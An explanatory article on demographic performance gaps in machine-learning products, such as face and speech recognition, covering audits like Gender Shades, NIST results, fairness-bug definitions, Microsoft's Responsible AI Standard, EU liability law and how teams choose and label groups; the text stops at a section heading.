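# Demographic performance gaps as quality defects: how machine-learning product teams measure, weigh and report them

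## What a demographic performance gap is

A demographic performance gap is a difference in how well a product works for groups of people defined by traits such as age, sex, skin tone, dialect or disability. The products discussed here use machine learning, so their behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They include phones that turn speech into text and border gates that compare a traveller's face with a passport photo. These products make mistakes with every group, and the gap is how much more often they do so with some groups than with others.

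When a product has a demographic performance gap, it works less well for some groups of people than for others. Researchers call this a quality-of-service harm, to distinguish it from the harm of being denied a loan or a job by an automated decision. A team can treat the gap as a quality defect, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and put it in the same queue as crashes and fast battery drain. To do that, the team needs a number to start from, and the overall error rate, usually the first one it has, is a poor choice.

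### How an average hides a gap

To measure how often a product makes mistakes, a team needs a test set, which is a collection of examples with known answers. For a speech recogniser, these are recordings that people have transcribed. The team runs the product on every example and divides the number of wrong answers by the number of examples to get the error rate. Speech researchers usually count by word. Their word error rate is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recogniser writes "turn of the chicken lights", two of the five words are wrong and the word error rate is 40%.

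The aggregate error rate is an average over the whole test set, so larger groups affect it more. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give an extreme case in which 90 of 100 test examples come from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong is 90% accurate, although it does not work at all for group B. Computing the rate for each group separately, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation, reveals the gap. The US Food and Drug Administration requires the same of clinical trials, by race, gender and age.

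Real cases are milder than this and easier to miss. Suppose a voice-command product has 1,000,000 weekly users who each give it 10 commands a week. The users fall into three groups, which might be speakers of three dialects.

| Group | Weekly users | Commands a week | Commands that fail | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 9,000,000 | 5% | 450,000 |
| B | 80,000 | 800,000 | 12% | 96,000 |
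| C | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 5.86% | 586,000 |

The aggregate failure rate is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of the commands: 0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 12% + 0.02 × 20% = 5.86%. Suppose the company has a release criterion, a condition fixed in advance, under which the product ships only if no more than 6% of commands fail. The product meets the criterion and ships. It would still meet it with 14,000 more failures a week, even if all of them fell on group C and raised that group's rate from 20% to 27%.

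The 5.86% figure correctly gives the chance that a randomly chosen command will fail, and nine in ten commands come from group A. But a typical user in group A has a command fail about once every two weeks, while a typical user in group C has two fail every week and may well conclude that the product is broken.

Splitting results by one trait at a time can still hide a gap. If a product works badly for women over 65, the figure for all women averages them with younger women, and the figure for everyone over 65 averages them with men the same age. Researchers call a group defined by two or more traits an intersectional group. A study of such groups brought performance gaps to the attention of the companies selling the products.

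### Gender Shades and the vendors' response

Specialists knew before *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) that face software worked better on some groups than on others. The Federation of American Scientists report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. *Gender Shades* added a test of named commercial products, with results broken down by two traits at once.

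The products were gender classifiers, which take a photo of a face and return "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ each sold one to software developers, and none gave accuracy figures on existing test sets in its documentation. Those test sets would not have helped much. In one that the US government had released as geographically diverse, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were women with darker skin.

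So the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the products. These were easy pictures, posed and mostly well lit. The error rates were as follows.

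| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The results were even worse for women with the darkest skin type. MIT News reported that two of the systems misclassified 46.5% and 46.8% of them, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

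Microsoft's row shows how much the overall error rate depends on the make-up of the test set. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces but accounted for about 70% of the errors. If Microsoft's four group error rates stayed the same but the groups appeared in the proportions of the government test set, the overall error rate would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%. This calculation isolates the effect of the mix and does not predict a real score, because the photos in the government set were harder.

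Photo quality cannot fully explain the gap. The African parliaments had worse photographs on the whole, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and covered a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women. The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known evaluations of this sort as exploratory, because ruling out every other factor is so hard.

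In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. According to FAS, Microsoft improved by balancing its training data. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, because the test set included many of the people for whom the products had been failing. The same improvement would barely change the average for a user base like that of the voice-command product, where the worst-served group gives 2% of the commands.

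Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's classifier was wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women, compared with 8.7% overall. The classifier from Kairos, a smaller vendor, was wrong for 22.5% of them, compared with 6.6% overall. The companies named in 2018 had improved and these two lagged behind, which suggests that public naming contributed to the improvement. This isn't proof, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos on this test before, and they may have been improving too.

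In January 2019, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main complaint was that the paper had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender or a smile, but presented the result as a weakness of facial recognition, which matches one face to another. Amazon's Rekognition does both, using different technology and training data for each. Wood was right that a gender classifier's results don't show how often facial recognition makes false matches. But Amazon also sold the gender classifier, and his complaint doesn't refute the paper's finding about that feature.

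Wood also complained that the researchers had tested a version Amazon replaced in November 2018, and that they had not stated their confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards an answer. The first complaint is partly fair, though customers still had the older version in August. The second is weaker than it seems. In *Gender Shades*, only IBM's classifier reported confidence, and its scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If Amazon's classifier behaved the same way, a stricter threshold would have replaced many wrong answers for darker-skinned women with no answer, and the product would still have worked less well for them.

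In its last reply, Amazon said it had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnicities, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The two tests are hard to compare because Amazon's post gives no error rate for any group and divides people by ethnicity rather than skin type. Quite possibly, both were right and the November version had fixed the problem.

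### The same pattern in speech

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford extended the approach of *Gender Shades* from faces to speech, testing Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft's speech recognisers on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, they used more than 2,000 samples, with the Black speakers drawn from the Corpus of Regional African American Language and the white speakers from a collection of interviews with Californians.

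The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems showed a gap of roughly that proportion, even between speakers of the same gender and age. Inverse's *Listen to me* reports that Apple's system had the widest gap, with error rates of 45% for Black speakers and 23% for white speakers. It also reports that the systems did worse with Black men (41%) than with Black women (30%), while the rates for white men and women were closer. In the face study, women had worse results than men, so a team can't assume that the group with the worst results in one product will also have the worst results in another.

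Since the two sets of interviews came from different projects, part of the gap might have come from what people talked about or how they phrased it. To address this, the researchers compared Black and white speakers saying the same sequences of words. Barocas and colleagues explain that this let the researchers attribute the gap with fair confidence to the acoustic model, which handles the sounds of speech, rather than to the component that handles vocabulary and word order. Koenecke suspected that the companies had trained their systems mostly on the English of white Americans, but the training data was not public.

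For a product team, the rate of severe failures matters more than the average error rate. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The rate of these nearly useless transcripts differs by a factor of more than ten, while the word error rates differ by a factor of less than two. People using a voice-command product notice the severe failures because a command with half its words wrong will hardly ever work, while a single wrong word often does no harm.

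### Where the gaps stand now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of face recognition algorithms that companies choose to submit, and publishes the results. The algorithms give each pair of photos a similarity score, and a pair that scores at or above a decision threshold counts as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. In its first large study of demographic differences, in 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

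Overall accuracy has improved since. FAS reports that errors in comparing two good photos fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. As of March 2026, the best algorithm missed about one in 500 true matches when set strictly enough to wrongly match mugshots of two different people once in a million comparisons.

The gaps have persisted despite this progress. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that different companies led NIST's September 2026 rankings but the differences between groups remained. FAS calculated from NIST's March 2025 data that, among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate for people born in West Africa averaged about 23 times the rate for people born in Eastern Europe. The rate was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20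 to 35.

The figure most likely to make headlines is larger. With the top-ranked algorithm, West African women over 65 had 358 times as many false positives as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or roughly one in 50 comparisons against one in 15,000. That ratio deserves some suspicion because it compares two extremes out of fifty groups. Narrow groups also have fewer photos, so both rates are noisy, and dividing one by the other makes the noise worse. Wrongly labelled photos, which may be more common in some countries' records, would also show up as false matches. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that in practice the company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups, but he gave no data that an outsider could check, and he has an interest in the answer. The 23-fold average rests on far more photos than the 358-fold ratio and is the better figure to quote,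 though wrongly labelled photos could affect it too.

When a system searches for a face in a large database, the makeup of the database can also affect the gap between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, points out results in which the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. Other results in the same table stayed within a factor of three. The database accounts for some of the difference, because the more faces of one group it contains, the more chances there are of a false match within that group. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, a ratio of a little over three, which leaves most of the 200-fold difference unexplained. West African women had a higher false alarm rate than European women even though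 the database held only 10,675 of them.

The differences between algorithms are encouraging because they show that some vendors can reduce a gap, though a general rise in accuracy does not automatically do so. FAS followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC had narrowed their gaps by region of birth, sex and age, SenseTime's had widened, and the rest were mixed. In the related field of estimating age from a photo, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

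The current gap in speech recognition is harder to establish. Koenecke's figures of 35% and 19% come from the recognisers of 2020, so they can't be used as the gap in a product on sale in 2026. A team that builds on a current recogniser needs to repeat the comparison with recordings of the people who will use the product.

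## What it means to call a gap a quality defect

The voice-command product passed its release criterion even though one command in five failed for group C. The company's only written requirement concerns average performance, so if those users complain, it can truthfully answer that the product meets its specification. To call the gap a defect, someone has to name a requirement that the product misses.

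### Defects and fairness bugs

In software engineering, a defect, or bug, is commonly defined as an imperfection in a program that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers on testing machine-learning software for unfairness, starts from this definition. A calculator that answers 5 to 2 + 2 has a bug because nobody disputes the required answer, but a web page that takes four seconds to load has one only if its makers promised something faster or its users could reasonably expect it. Engineers call speed a non-functional requirement because it concerns how well software does its job rather than which jobs it does, and Chen and colleagues put fairness in the same class.

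They define a fairness bug as an imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required fairness conditions, and add that the required conditions depend on the definition of fairness the developers have adopted. To compare groups, developers also need a threshold above which a difference counts. Whether the voice-command product's failure rates of 5%, 12% and 20% reveal a fairness bug therefore depends on the fairness definition and threshold its developers choose.

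| Condition the developers adopt | Fairness bug? |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness: the software does not use group membership as an input | No |
| No group's failure rate is more than 5 points above group A's | Yes, for groups B and C |
| No group's failure rate is more than 10 points above group A's | Yes, for group C |
| No group's failure rate is more than 20 points above group A's | No |

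The product is the same in every row. Fairness through unawareness is an especially weak condition here because a speaker's dialect is audible in the recording even if no one labels it.

Fairness bugs are also harder to catch than ordinary ones. An ordinary test runs one input and checks the output against the right answer. When the recogniser mishears a command from group C, the test records an error, but group A's users get errors of that kind too. The team can find the bug only by comparing many results from one group with many from another.

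The choice of condition matters even more when software makes decisions about people. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-scoring system. Statistical parity requires the system to give good scores to equal proportions of men and women. Equal opportunity requires that creditworthy men and creditworthy women have the same chance of a good score. Equalized odds also requires that men and women who are not creditworthy have the same chance of wrongly getting a good score.

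Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan, and 600 of the men and 400 of the women would repay it. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those people. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds because it makes no mistakes, but it violates statistical parity because it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the lender makes it approve 500 of each, it reaches parity by refusing 100 men who would have repaid and lending to 100 women who won't, which violates the other two conditions.

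Improving the model won't let it satisfy both equalized odds and equal approval rates. A group's approval rate is t × p + f × (1 − p), where p is the share of the group who would repay, t is the chance that the model approves someone who would, and f is the chance that it approves someone who wouldn't. Equalized odds makes t and f the same for men and women. With p at 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, the approval rates can match only if t equals f, which means the model is no more likely to approve people who would repay than people who wouldn't.

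This conflict doesn't arise in speech recognition, because every command a user speaks ought to work. No user corresponds to the applicant who wouldn't repay, so p is 1 for every group in the formula, and all three conditions reduce to equal success rates. The developers still have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, but not who deserves a working product. The defect framing therefore fits a speech recogniser much better than a lender's model.

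### Quality of service, allocation and stereotyping

Microsoft (2022) made a similar division in its Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for its product teams, including three fairness goals.

Goal F1, which covers the gaps in speech recognition, is to provide similar quality of service across demographic groups wherever Microsoft could remedy a difference by building the system differently. Teams set their own numerical targets for this goal.

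Goal F2 covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. Teams compare the rates at which groups receive the resource or opportunity, rather than error rates. This comparison is close to statistical parity, so the lender's perfect model would show a 20-point gap under F2 despite making no errors. Teams must try to reduce the gap and document any "justifiable factors" that account for any remaining gap.

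Goal F3 covers output that stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, such as an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman. Teams have to plan and run an evaluation, but unlike F1 and F2, F3 doesn't require numerical release criteria. Microsoft concedes that methods for reducing this kind of harm are less advanced than those for the harms covered by F1 and F2. A team can log a demeaning picture as a bug, but it is harder to say what measurement would show that the bug has been fixed.

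One fault can cause more than one of these harms. Suppose an employer uses a speech recogniser to transcribe job interviews and a second model to score the transcripts. If the recogniser garbles the answers of candidates with a certain accent, those candidates get worse service and, because their transcripts score badly, fewer job offers. An F2 comparison of job offers would reveal a problem, but the team would need the F1 comparison to trace it to the recogniser.

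The three labels come from the 2022 version of the Standard. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it had reorganised the Standard around models, platform services and applications. A garbled transcript, a refused loan and a demeaning picture are still different kinds of problem, however Microsoft organises its goals.

### Missing features, discrimination and "defective products"

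A missing feature is something useful that nobody required. If a company sells a recogniser for English, a customer who wants Welsh is asking for a new feature. Group C's users want existing commands to work for them as they do for other people, and the commands already do 80% of the time. Calling the gap a defect matters because a defect gets a severity and a deadline, while companies tend to rank feature requests by how many customers want them, so a request from 2% of users is rarely chosen.

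Unlawful discrimination is a legal category with its own tests. In EU law, a company discriminates indirectly when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify it objectively. Laws differ in which traits they protect and which settings they cover, so a product that fails speakers of a regional dialect may have a serious defect without breaking any discrimination law. A product can also discriminate unlawfully even if it meets every requirement its maker wrote.

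"Defective" has a narrower meaning in product liability law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this regime to software, including AI systems. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the text explicitly rules out fitness for use as the test.

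People can claim for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

Discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

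Most demographic performance gaps therefore fall outside the directive. If the voice-command product mishears a request for music, the user has no claim, however large the gap, but they may have one if it mishears "turn off the heater" and the flat burns. The directive lists voice assistants among the digital services that can count as part of a product. The court would ask what safety the public at large can expect, but it would also consider the specific needs of the group the manufacturer intended the product for, so a claimant could probably argue that the failure rate for their own dialect matters. The argument would be stronger for a device meant to detect an older person's cry for help, because the court must consider a product's failure to prevent damage when that is its purpose.

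Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a competitor's product has a smaller gap or because the same company later releases an update. A team can therefore narrow a gap without automatically conceding that the old version was legally defective.

The EU had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), published in October, Jahangir interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. In that debate, a Green MEP gave the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The charger is defective in both the legal and the engineering sense, whereas a speech recogniser that keeps getting one group's music requests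 wrong is defective only in the engineering sense.

### The argument for treating gaps as defects

The argument has three premises:

1. A product should work for the people to whom the company offers it.
2. If a group gets worse results than the requirement allows, the product does not work for that group.
3. When a product does not work for people to whom the company offers it, the failure belongs in the company's normal defect process.

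It follows that a gap that leaves a group below the requirement belongs in the normal defect process.

Not every gap is a defect. Suppose the company requires that no group's commands fail more than 10% of the time. Groups B and C exceed that limit, with failure rates of 12% and 20%. If their rates were 6% and 8%, there would still be a gap between them and group A, but no defect unless the company had also limited the difference between groups.

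The argument also doesn't depend on motives. A crash that affects one rare phone model is a bug even though few people own the phone and nobody meant to exclude them. Much of the framing's practical appeal is that engineers can log such a bug without first agreeing on a theory of justice. Companies have already extended the bug process to other harms. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "bug bar" that sets severity levels for common security vulnerabilities and content problems in AI systems.

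Each premise looks obvious for a speech recogniser that fails paying customers. Other cases put more strain on them.

#### A dialect the product never claimed to support

The company might tell group C that it never claimed to support their dialect. If "the people to whom the company offers it" means only the people listed in the documentation, the company can stop any gap from counting as a defect by taking the affected group off the list.

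A better reading is based on who can buy the product and what they could reasonably expect from the label. Someone who speaks a dialect of English and buys a product for English speakers has good reason to expect it to work. In Goal F1, Microsoft likewise tells teams to identify groups at risk based on the system's intended uses and where it will be deployed. The speakers of African American English in Koenecke's study live in the main market of all five companies whose recognisers she tested, so none of the five could plausibly call them unexpected users.

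Still, a company must be able to launch in one language, and sometimes one dialect, before another. Microsoft's Standard lets teams declare a use unsupported if they tell customers so. That seems acceptable when buyers learn of the limit before they pay and can get by without the product, but it is much less acceptable when an employer or a hospital has chosen the product for the people who use it. And if the company keeps selling to group C after measuring the 20% failure rate, a note in the documentation does little to help the 20,000 people who already use the product.

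The first premise therefore holds if the company's conduct determines whom it offers the product to. Accepting it commits the company only to recording the gap as a defect, not to delaying the launch until every dialect works equally well, since companies regularly ship products with known defects.

#### A credit model that reproduces real income differences

Suppose the lender's model approves fewer women because women in its market earn less and, at that income, more often fail to repay. The model's predictions are right, and it works for the lender, who bought it. The women it refuses are not its users in the ordinary sense. Whether the model falls below "the requirement" in the second premise depends on whether the lender adopted equalized odds or statistical parity, and the lender cannot determine which to adopt from the idea of a defect.

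The framing fits part of the case. If the model refused 20% of the women who would have repaid but only 10% of such men, the lender could treat the higher error rate for women as a defect like any other. Even this is hard to measure, because the lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. But better prediction won't remove the rest of the difference in approvals, which comes from a difference in incomes that may itself result from past discrimination.

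Goal F2 doesn't settle the matter either. Under it, teams should minimise differences in allocation while allowing for justifiable factors, but people disagree about whether income is one. Lawmakers, regulators and the lender's management have to decide that. An engineer who closes the ticket with "works as specified" makes the decision without the authority to do so.

#### A police face search that becomes more accurate

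A company that sells face-search software to a police force offers the product to the police, not to the people in the database. Read literally, the first premise protects the officers, who want correct matches, but not the person they might wrongly arrest. Companies can fix this by writing requirements for everyone a product affects. Goal F1 already covers "people impacted by the system" as well as its users.

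Greater accuracy affects the people in the database in two ways. Fewer false matches mean fewer innocent suspects, but more true matches make it easier for the police to find people, including someone who attended a lawful protest and would rather the police didn't know. If the search used to work badly on West African faces, fixing it better protects West Africans from mistakes but also makes them easier to surveil.

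Greater accuracy may also lead the police to search more. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches a year on members of one group, and 2% of the searches point to an innocent person, or 20 people in all. The vendor then cuts the rate to 0.5%, and the force comes to trust the tool and runs 10,000 searches a year, which point to 50 innocent people. The police now question more innocent people, even though the defect is smaller by every measure the vendor uses.

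This case limits the third premise. The high false match rate still belongs in the defect process, because leaving it unfixed would help nobody whom the police already search. But fixing it does not justify wider use, and the defect process has no step for deciding how much the police should search.

### Objections to the framing

Some critics object that calling a gap a defect makes an injustice look like a technical fault. The word "bug" suggests an accident, but a gap may come from decisions about whose voices to record and whose complaints to read. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* that fairness problems often arise from biases in data, requirements or design assumptions, not from functional failures. In that case the program may be working exactly as specified.

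The objection to the word "defect" is right, but it is a weaker reason to avoid the defect process. Calling a gap a defect settles who has to fix it and by when, but leaves open how it came about. When a team investigates a serious bug well, it asks why nobody caught it earlier, which in this case leads to the decisions about data and testing. A gap can be both an injustice and a defect, just as a landlord's broken boiler can be. The defect process can't provide redress to the people who spent three years repeating themselves to a machine, so a company that owes them an apology or compensation needs another way to give it.

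Another objection is that a team busy with repairs never asks whether the product should exist. For example, Microsoft nearly closed the gap in its gender classifier, one of those tested in *Gender Shades*, but a classifier that can only answer "male" or "female" can't be right about someone who is neither. Comparing error rates between men and women would not reveal this error.

The usual reply is that a separate, earlier review should deal with the question. Microsoft requires teams to complete an impact assessment and have reviewers approve it before development starts. It also restricts some uses outright and sends sensitive ones to a central office for extra review. The criteria Microsoft gave in 2026 for a sensitive use include the potential to restrict human rights, with computer vision in public spaces as an example. The office received more than 450 such cases in the year to June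 2026. The 2022 Standard lists discontinuing a system among the options if later evidence shows that it does not do what the company built it for.

This reply works where such a review exists and can reject the use. In a company without one, people may discuss harm only in the defect process, and they will then take an empty bug list as permission to ship. A team can guard against this by stating in the report of a gap whether anyone has approved the use itself, and by keeping that approval separate from decisions about the gap.

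The most serious objection follows from Chen and colleagues' definition. If a fairness bug is a departure from the condition that the developers adopted, the developers decide what counts as one. The voice-command company could eliminate its defects by setting its limit at 25% for every group, without changing the product.

There is also no professional consensus to hold the company to. Magalhães and colleagues report that practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies and how to balance it against accuracy. To test whether the answer depends on who gives it, they had 27 pairs of software engineering students prioritise 24 possible features of an imaginary bank's AI system for approving loans. The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ member and the 14 pairs without both generally favoured the fair features, but the first group rejected the unfair ones more consistently.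 This evidence is weak because the sample is small, all the participants were students, and the researchers chose sexual orientation as the trait to analyse after the sessions, since it happened to divide the pairs evenly. They also decided which features counted as unfair. Still, the study gives a little support to the plausible idea that a requirement reflects the people who write it.

Defenders of the framing can answer that someone always sets the standard. When the voice-command company adopted its 6% limit on the average, it also accepted a 20% failure rate for group C, probably without noticing. A written requirement for each group makes that decision visible, so colleagues, customers or regulators can dispute it. The requirement need not be entirely the company's choice either, since the law sets limits and users have reasonable expectations regardless of what the company specifies.

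That answer is sound but depends on outsiders seeing the requirement and having some say in it. Microsoft's Standard partly meets these conditions. Teams must tell customers which groups may get results below the minimum, but consulting members of those groups is only recommended. The team itself chooses the minimum and which groups to list. If a company never lists speakers of group C's dialect, it will never find them below the requirement, whatever minimum it sets.

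## Which groups to measure, and how a team knows who belongs to them

Before a company can compare groups, it has to choose them and find out which group each test example comes from. The voice-command product's table has three rows, but no account setting records which dialect a user speaks.

### Choosing traits and cutting them into groups

The voice-command product could affect people other than its account holders, including their children, their visitors and anyone who tried it for a week and gave up. Usage logs contain almost nothing from those who gave up, although they may be the people the product served worst.

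The team then has to decide which traits could plausibly change performance. Barocas and colleagues note that race, gender, age, skin tone, facial hair, hairstyle, glasses, expression and pose all affect face software. For a speech recogniser, the candidates are traits that change how people sound or which words they choose, such as dialect, age, sex, a speech disability or a different first language. Religion probably doesn't belong on this list, though it might for a face product, because some people cover their hair for religious reasons. Leaving out traits with no plausible effect also means the team doesn't collect personal data it doesn't need.

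Some of these traits are observable properties, such as skin tone or hairstyle, while others are social categories, such as race and gender. Barocas and colleagues see a trade-off between the two. Observable properties are closer to what the software processes, but results for them show little about whether a disadvantaged group is getting a worse product. Results for social categories do show this, but the categories vary between countries, and it is often hard to tell who belongs to one without asking.

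How finely a team divides a trait also matters, because a broad group can hide a defect just as an overall average can. Suppose the voice-command product fails on 8% of commands from people aged 60 and over, which is within the limit of 10% for every group. If three-quarters of this group's commands come from people aged 60 to 74 and fail 6% of the time, the remaining quarter, from people aged 75 and over, fail 14% of the time, which is above the limit.

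### How quickly combinations multiply

Dividing people into finer groups or by more traits soon leaves too few examples in each group. Suppose the team draws 10,000 commands at random, 200 of them from group C, and the other traits divide those 200 evenly.

| Traits combined | Groups | Test commands in each part of group C |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect (3 categories) | 3 | 200 |
| Dialect and sex (2) | 6 | 100 |
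| Dialect, sex and age band (5) | 30 | 20 |
| Dialect, sex, age band and speech disability (2) | 60 | 10 |

The last row is optimistic because most people don't have a speech disability, so some of the 60 groups would be empty. If the team also wants results for each trait alone and for every partial combination, such as all women over 75, it has to compute 4 × 3 × 6 × 3 − 1 = 215 rates in total. Each factor is a trait's number of categories plus one for "any", and subtracting 1 removes the group that contains everyone.

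A real dataset has the same problem. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a public collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people that Sony's AI researchers built to test software for performance gaps between groups. It records 6 pronoun categories, 5 age groups, 20 regions of ancestry and 6 skin types, which makes 3,600 possible combinations. Only 1,234 of these contain any images, and the median among those is 9 images, so a single mistake in a group of that size changes its error rate by about 11 percentage points.

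It would still be a mistake to drop combinations altogether, because Xiang and colleagues found the largest disparities between groups defined by several traits at once. Evaluators often use skin tone as a proxy for ancestry, but groups defined by both had much larger disparities than groups defined by only one. Some of that difference may be noise from very small groups, as with the 358-fold ratio in face recognition.

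A team also cannot copy its list of weak groups from someone else's test, because weak groups can differ between models. In tests of two face detectors on FHIBE, RetinaFace did worst on people with he/him pronouns, skin type II and African ancestry. MTCNN did worst on people with he/him pronouns, skin type IV and European ancestry, and best on people with she/her pronouns, skin type II and African ancestry.

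A workable compromise is to measure every chosen trait separately and add only the combinations the team has a reason to check. That reason might be an earlier finding, a cluster of complaints, or a mechanism, such as older speakers using a stronger form of group C's dialect. The team can then recruit enough people from each of those groups instead of relying on a random sample to include them. Barocas and colleagues likewise consider conclusive tests most feasible for a few particularly salient groups, and they recommend roughly equal amounts of data from each.

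### Ways to learn who belongs to a group

The most direct method is to ask users. Self-report lets people say how they identify, which matters when an official document records a gender they don't accept. But some users won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Self-report also works better for age than for dialect, since many people think they have no accent or don't know what linguists call theirs.

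Paying people to provide recordings or photos gives a team much more control, because it can recruit members of rare groups, ask them about themselves and obtain their consent. This can be expensive. Sony's team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent roughly $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project at some point over two to three years.

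The main error in paid collection comes from who takes part and how they behave. Barocas and colleagues cite research in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the samples that might have improved products for them. Participants also tend to provide cleaner material than ordinary users do. People in FHIBE's photos usually stand close to the camera and in the centre of the frame, which probably helps explain why many models did better on those photos than on images from the web. Similarly, a voice-command product would perform better on recordings of people reading prompts in a quiet room than it does in ordinary use.

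A public dataset built with consent saves a team that expense, but its participants may not resemble the product's users. Sony's FHIBE covers 81 countries and areas, and 44.7% of it comes from Africa. It is useful for finding failures that other datasets miss, but it is a poor guide to the average experience of customers in Finland. Its participants are between 18 and 75, so a team can't use it to test how a product works for children or people over 75. Sony collected disability status but publishes only totals, to protect participants. Participants can withdraw at any time, and Sony then tries to replace their images, so tests run a year apart may use slightly different images.

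Employee volunteers cost even less, and many teams can recruit them. They can help catch gross failures before launch, but they are a poor sample. Staff are mostly of working age, live near the company's offices and know how to phrase commands the product will understand. Some may also prefer not to tell their employer about a disability, or may feel unable to refuse when asked.

Names and addresses are convenient for inferring ethnic group because the company already has them. If most people with a certain surname, or in a certain district, belong to one group, the team can assign each user a probability of belonging to it. This method can misclassify people who took a spouse's surname or live outside the areas where their group is concentrated. Barocas and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that inferring membership imposes labels on people and may suggest that everyone in a group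 shares the trait used to identify them.

Finally, annotators can label what they see in photos or hear in recordings. They can label old data whose subjects the team cannot contact, but their labels record only how a person appears to a stranger. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, argue that the choice between self-report and outside labels should depend on the question. Self-report suits a test of how a product works for people with a given identity, and outside labels suit a test of how it responds to a given appearance. Software can also label photos, but it must first detect the face, so it tends to leave out people whom face detectors miss.

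### How wrong labels shrink a gap

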